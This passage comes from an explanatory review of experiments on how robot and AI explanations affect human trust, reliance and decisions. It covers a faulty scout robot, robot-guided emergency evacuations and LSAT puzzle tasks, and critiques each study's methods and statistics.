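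One version of the robot was always right. The other had a faulty camera that missed armed gunmen, so it sometimes declared a dangerous building safe. Some participants heard only the verdict. Others also heard how confident the robot was, for example 78%, or what its chemical sensor, camera and microphone had detected. The analysis covered 140 people, with these averages for the faulty robot:

| | Verdict only | With confidence | With sensor readings |
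|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the robot's ability (1 to 7) | 4.31 | 6.15 | 6.07 |
| Recommendations followed | 74.2% | 84.6% | 81.5% |
| Correct decisions | 71.9% | 91.9% | 87.0% |
| Successful missions | 52.2% | 97.1% | 93.7% |

Both kinds of explanation significantly increased trust, correct decisions and mission success. Compliance also rose, but not significantly. With the faultless robot, explanations had no significant effect on any measure, probably because people had little need for them.

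People's decisions suggest that explanations helped them tell the faulty robot's right advice from its wrong advice, even though their trust scores look poorly calibrated. When the robot with the broken camera explained itself, people trusted it almost as much as the robot that was always right and explained nothing (6.39). The faulty robot was wrong about 16.7% of the time. If that share was the same in every group, the averages imply that people who heard only the verdict followed about 78% of its right advice and 57% of its wrong advice. People given confidence levels followed about 96% of the right advice and 28% of the wrong advice, and those given sensor readings followed about 91% of the right advice and a third of the wrong advice. Overall compliance hides this change because people accepted more of the good advice and less of the bad.

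Wang and colleagues reasonably suggest that participants trusted the faulty robot more because its explanations made it more useful. When the robot reports "safe" with low confidence, a person knows to put on protective gear, so the robot's mistakes do less harm. Their high trust could still cause trouble if participants later ignored the robot's explanations.

People who heard the confidence levels also rated their understanding of the robot's decision-making much higher than people who heard only the verdict did (5.51 against 3.66 out of 7). But a percentage doesn't show how the robot reached its decision, and these participants couldn't have told a technician that the camera was broken.

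Excluding participants with incomplete data may have exaggerated the benefit. *The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016), a second paper on the same project, reports that everyone excluded for this reason had received explanations. The researchers assigned 25 people to the faulty robot with confidence levels but analysed only 19. Even if the other six had decided no better than people who heard only the verdict, the group would have averaged about 87% correct decisions, still far above the verdict-only group's 72%. The researchers also recruited the groups with the helpful explanations in a later round, so they were partly comparing two batches of participants.

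The questionnaire covered the robot's ability, benevolence and integrity, but the published analysis covers only ability. Benevolence is more closely related to the robot's decision criteria. In this simulation, a robot that gave little weight to its teammate's health would declare buildings safe more readily to finish sooner. Wang and colleagues kept the weights the same for everyone, so their results don't show whether explanations help people recognise a robot with the wrong priorities.

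### Reasons that nobody can check

One explanation in the second paper, which reported readings from the chemical sensor and the camera but not the microphone, didn't work. With the faulty robot, participants who received it made the correct decision 74.0% of the time and rated their trust at 4.28, about the same as participants who received no explanation.

The two-sensor explanation was just as truthful, but participants couldn't use it to find the robot's mistakes, probably because it left out the microphone. When the camera finds no gunmen, a person who suspects the camera is broken still doesn't know whether there are any. If the microphone has picked up hostile voices, the person has a reason to put on the gear whatever the robot recommends.

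A reason can still persuade people when they have no way to check it. Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, had people follow a robot through a simulated office. It led them in a figure of eight around some cubicles before it found the meeting room. An emergency then began, and a crowd ran one way while the robot pointed the other. The robot invited participants to follow it and gave one of three reasons or none:

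| The robot's message | People who followed it |
|---|---|
| No message | 12% |
| An invitation to follow | 22% |
| An invitation "because I am a robot" | 25% |
| An invitation "because I am an emergency robot" | 32% |
| An invitation "because I know the closest exit" | 44% |

The message about the closest exit worked significantly better than the plain invitation (p = 0.018). But the two exits were equally far away, so the most persuasive reason gave people a false impression, which they could not check while a timer was counting down.

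"Because I am a robot" is phrased as a reason but tells people nothing they can't see. The abstract states that even uninformative explanations like this made people more likely to follow the robot. The evidence for this is weak, because the difference between 22% and 25% could easily be chance, the paper's conclusion reports that the effect was not significant, and the group that saw no message came from an earlier study. A longer explanation persuaded no more people than a short one and delayed their evacuation by about seven seconds.

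Both exits were safe, so following the robot was never a mistake. The experiment shows that giving reasons can increase compliance with a robot that has just performed badly, but it can't show whether those reasons lead people to better decisions.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) found a similar contrast with language models. In their study, explanations increased reliance on a model's answers, while sources and inconsistencies within an explanation reduced reliance on wrong answers. Like the microphone, an inconsistency is useful because it gives people a sign that something is wrong even when they don't know the right answer.

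### The same help on two different tasks

Whether people can check an explanation also depends on the task. Cohen, Feng and colleagues studied this with language models and an image-recognition program instead of robots in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026). The tasks were visual puzzles in which people work out a missing panel, and logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test.

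In the first experiment, 27 people answered each puzzle three times: alone, after seeing the AI's answer, and after seeing an explanation of it. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence barely changed when they saw the answer but rose significantly after the explanation (p = 0.010), even though their accuracy did not improve at that step.

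In two further experiments, separate groups of 20 people received different kinds of help. The AI was right on six of every ten questions. Cohen and colleagues measured how often people accepted its right answers, and how often they recovered from its wrong ones by finding the correct answer themselves. Recovery is harder than rejecting bad advice, because someone can reject a wrong answer and then choose another wrong one.

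| Help given with the AI's answer | Puzzles: right answers accepted | Puzzles: errors recovered | Logic: right answers accepted | Logic: errors recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation by a language model | 84.2% | 16.2% | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| Probability of each possible answer | 75.8% | 37.5% | 55.0% | 35.0% |

The language model's explanations were associated with the lowest recovery rate of any kind of help on the puzzles, though the differences were not quite significant (p = 0.055). On the logic questions, people who received these explanations got 72.5% right, compared with 48.5% for people who saw only the AI's answer (p < 0.001) and 55.5% for people who read explanations by human experts.

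A likely reason is that the logic questions were in words, so a reader could compare each step of a written argument with the question and notice one that didn't follow. To check a written description of a visual pattern, a reader has to find the pattern in the picture, which is most of the work of solving the puzzle. However, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the explanations for the puzzles and ChatGPT-5 wrote those for the logic questions, so the choice of model may explain some of the difference. The paper also reports exactly the same test statistic for recovery and for accuracy on the logic questions. One of these is probably a copying error, which makes the evidence on recovery less reliable.

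Even the best group corrected fewer than half of the AI's mistakes, but it was the only group on the logic questions to beat the 60% that anyone could have scored by accepting every AI answer. People who saw only the AI's answer showed clear disuse, rejecting over a third of its right answers, which partly explains their lower scores.

Cohen and colleagues also calculated that accuracy on the puzzles would have been 69.5% if the AI had decided whenever its top answer was well ahead of the second, and the person had decided the rest. People who saw the probabilities and decided everything themselves were 60.5% accurate. The calculation was done afterwards on the same participants' answers, so the result needs a new test. A coffee robot could similarly ask its user only when two routes have nearly equal scores.

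On both tasks in Cohen, Feng and Bloch's study, the kind of help with the highest average ratings for trust and clarity also led to the highest accuracy. An earlier abstract stated that trust, confidence and perceived clarity are poor predictors of how well people and AI perform together. The current version has dropped this claim, which these results count against. Ratings can still mislead, as the rise in confidence in the first experiment shows.

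### When explanations leave trust unchanged

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, the large comparison that favoured counterfactuals, found no effect of explanations on trust. Its 286 participants answered 14 common-sense questions about imaginary people, with advice from a robot pictured on the screen. The advice was wrong on five of the questions. Seven groups each received a different kind of explanation, and an eighth received none.

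Average trust scores ranged from 60.5 to 66.2, and the group that had no explanations averaged 63.1. The kind of explanation had no significant effect on how often people accepted right or wrong advice, or on how many questions they answered correctly. With about 36 people in each group, the study could have missed modest differences.

People who rated the robot as more explainable also trusted it more (a correlation of 0.56) and answered slightly more questions correctly (0.15). The researchers conclude from the first correlation that an explainable agent is inherently more trustworthy. Their own experiment gives little support for this, because participants rated counterfactuals as significantly more explainable than no explanation, but being randomly assigned to receive counterfactuals did not significantly raise their trust. The correlation may instead have arisen because people who liked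 the robot rated it highly on everything.

The quiz gave participants few chances to calibrate their trust. The instructions said that a different robot answered each question, so nobody could learn how reliable any one robot was. Every explanation supported the robot's advice, even when the advice was wrong. The faulty scout's confidence fell when its sensors disagreed, which alerted people to its mistakes, but people taking the quiz could judge the advice only by their own knowledge. This may be why confidence levels helped with the scout, while quiz participants rated probability scores as the worst explanation.

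Explanations didn't change trust in the Scout Exploration Game either, but its scouts always reached their destination. In the driving simulator described earlier, where people had learned to recognize a bad reason, the form of explanation did affect how often they accepted wrong advice.

### When trust is the only outcome

Some studies find that explanations raise trust, but this doesn't always mean that people trust the robot for the right reasons. Mark Edmonds and colleagues built a robot that learned to open medicine bottles (*Science Robotics*, 2019). It used one model of the order of its actions and another of what its hand should feel. Showing people the robot's decisions as it worked led to more trust than giving them a written summary.

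The explanations that best fostered trust did not come from the parts of the system that contributed most to its performance. A user could therefore trust the robot because of a part that had little to do with its success. This would be harmless until the more important part failed, when the user might still see a familiar, reassuring display while the robot's grip was going wrong.

*Robots are enforcing rules. How they treat people matters* (University of Michigan School of Information, 2026) reports a study by Xin Ye and Lionel Robert of robots in positions of authority, such as security robots. Clear explanations and consistent rule enforcement increased people's trust in the robots. Consistency is some evidence that a robot deserves trust, since it shows that the robot isn't singling people out. A clear explanation is weaker evidence, because a robot can explain a mistaken decision as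 clearly as a sound one.

Unlike someone taking advice, a person stopped by a security robot may also have to obey it whether they trust it or not, so the usual test of whether people accept good advice and reject bad advice doesn't quite apply. A better test would be whether people appeal the robot's wrong decisions and accept its right ones. An explanation that makes people feel fairly treated could discourage them from appealing when they should.

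### Following a robot into danger

Under pressure, people may follow a robot even after seeing it fail. *Why people in an experiment followed flawed robots into mortal danger* (Turlock Journal, 2026) reports that nearly three in five participants did so in a virtual-reality study led by the University of California, Merced. The Korean news report *화재 속 로봇 말에 5명 중 3명, 비상구 외면하고 불길속으로 향했다* (홍, 2026) gives more details.

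A robot guided about 300 students through a virtual copy of a real laboratory. It took two wrong turns and admitted each mistake. Then a simulated fire or shooting began. For the fire, a device around the participant's neck released the smell of smoke and a heater blew hot air. The robot announced an emergency and told the participant to follow, and 59% of participants walked past a safe exit or hiding place towards the flames or gunfire. The figure was 69% for a humanoid robot and 49% for one that didn't look human. When the robot was switched off instead, everyone escaped or hid.

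That last result shows that people took the danger seriously and could find safety on their own. The robot made their decisions much worse. The researchers think severe stress narrows people's attention and makes them want to rely on others, which is dangerous when they treat a fallible machine as a well-meaning companion.

The robot gave an order with no reason, so this study didn't test explanations in the way the evacuation study did. The robot's admissions told people something true and relevant about its reliability, but most people still followed it. Finding out whether the admissions made people more cautious would require comparing this robot with one that took the same wrong turns and said nothing. An admission might even reassure people by suggesting that the robot can detect its own mistakes.

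The result fits earlier experiments. In Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), people in a mock building fire followed a guide robot that had proved unreliable, including some who had been told by the researchers that it had broken down. In UC Merced's *Study* (2024), about two-thirds of people let a robot change their minds in simulated life-or-death decisions, although the researchers had told them its advice could be wrong. The advice was random. A general warning that a robot makes mistakes doesn't help people judge whether it is making one now.

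Virtual reality can reproduce how people behave in a physical emergency staged for research. *Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* reports a virtual version of an evacuation study that researchers had already run in a real building. Participants' choice of exit, evacuation time and trust in the robot closely matched across the two settings. In both, though, participants had volunteered for a study and may have assumed that nobody would let them come to harm.

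Other research suggests that errors do damage trust. Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues (2026), in *Why a friendlier robot loses your trust faster when It messes up*, found that people became more suspicious of a humanoid robot when it made errors, especially if it was an expressive conversation partner. In the Merced study, people were more willing to follow a humanoid robot that had erred than one that didn't look human. Both results can be true, because an attitude like suspicion may not change behaviour. Someone may think less of a robot after a wrong turn and still follow it when the room fills with smoke. An experiment could measure suspicion just before the emergency to test whether it affects what people do next.

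If people reason this badly under stress, a robot should explain its limits before an emergency. During one, pointing out the marked exits would be safer than relying on people to judge the robot's reasons.

### How long people have known the robot

Most of these experiments were short. The quiz took about 25 minutes, and the missions with the scout took up to an hour and a half. The scout's teammates learned after every building whether it had been right, which made its reliability unusually easy to judge. Someone using a robot at home may never find out that a different route would have been better.

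When a robot rarely fails, users also learn little about its reliability from a short period of good service. Suppose a user thinks the coffee robot is equally likely to make mistakes on 1% or 10% of deliveries. After five faultless deliveries, the user should be only about 62% sure that the 1% rate is correct, rising to about 87% after 20. A study that ends after a few tasks may therefore record high trust in a robot with either error rate, and that trust would be equally reasonable in both cases.

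A robot's early mistakes can have a lasting effect on trust. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment by Desai and colleagues in which an early drop in a robot's reliability lowered people's trust much more than a later one did. Two users with equally reliable robots could therefore trust them to different degrees because one robot happened to fail in its first week.

An explanation could give a user information that would otherwise take months to collect. Suppose the coffee robot has made three mistakes in 1,000 deliveries, all among the 20 trips past a glass door. Its overall error rate is 0.3%, but near glass doors it is 15%. A user who has watched it for a few weeks has probably never seen it fail and has no reason to treat those doors differently. The robot could say, "I have trouble seeing glass, so please walk with me past the patio door." That would lower the user's trust near the patio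 door and leave it high elsewhere, and the user could check the claim by watching the robot at the door.
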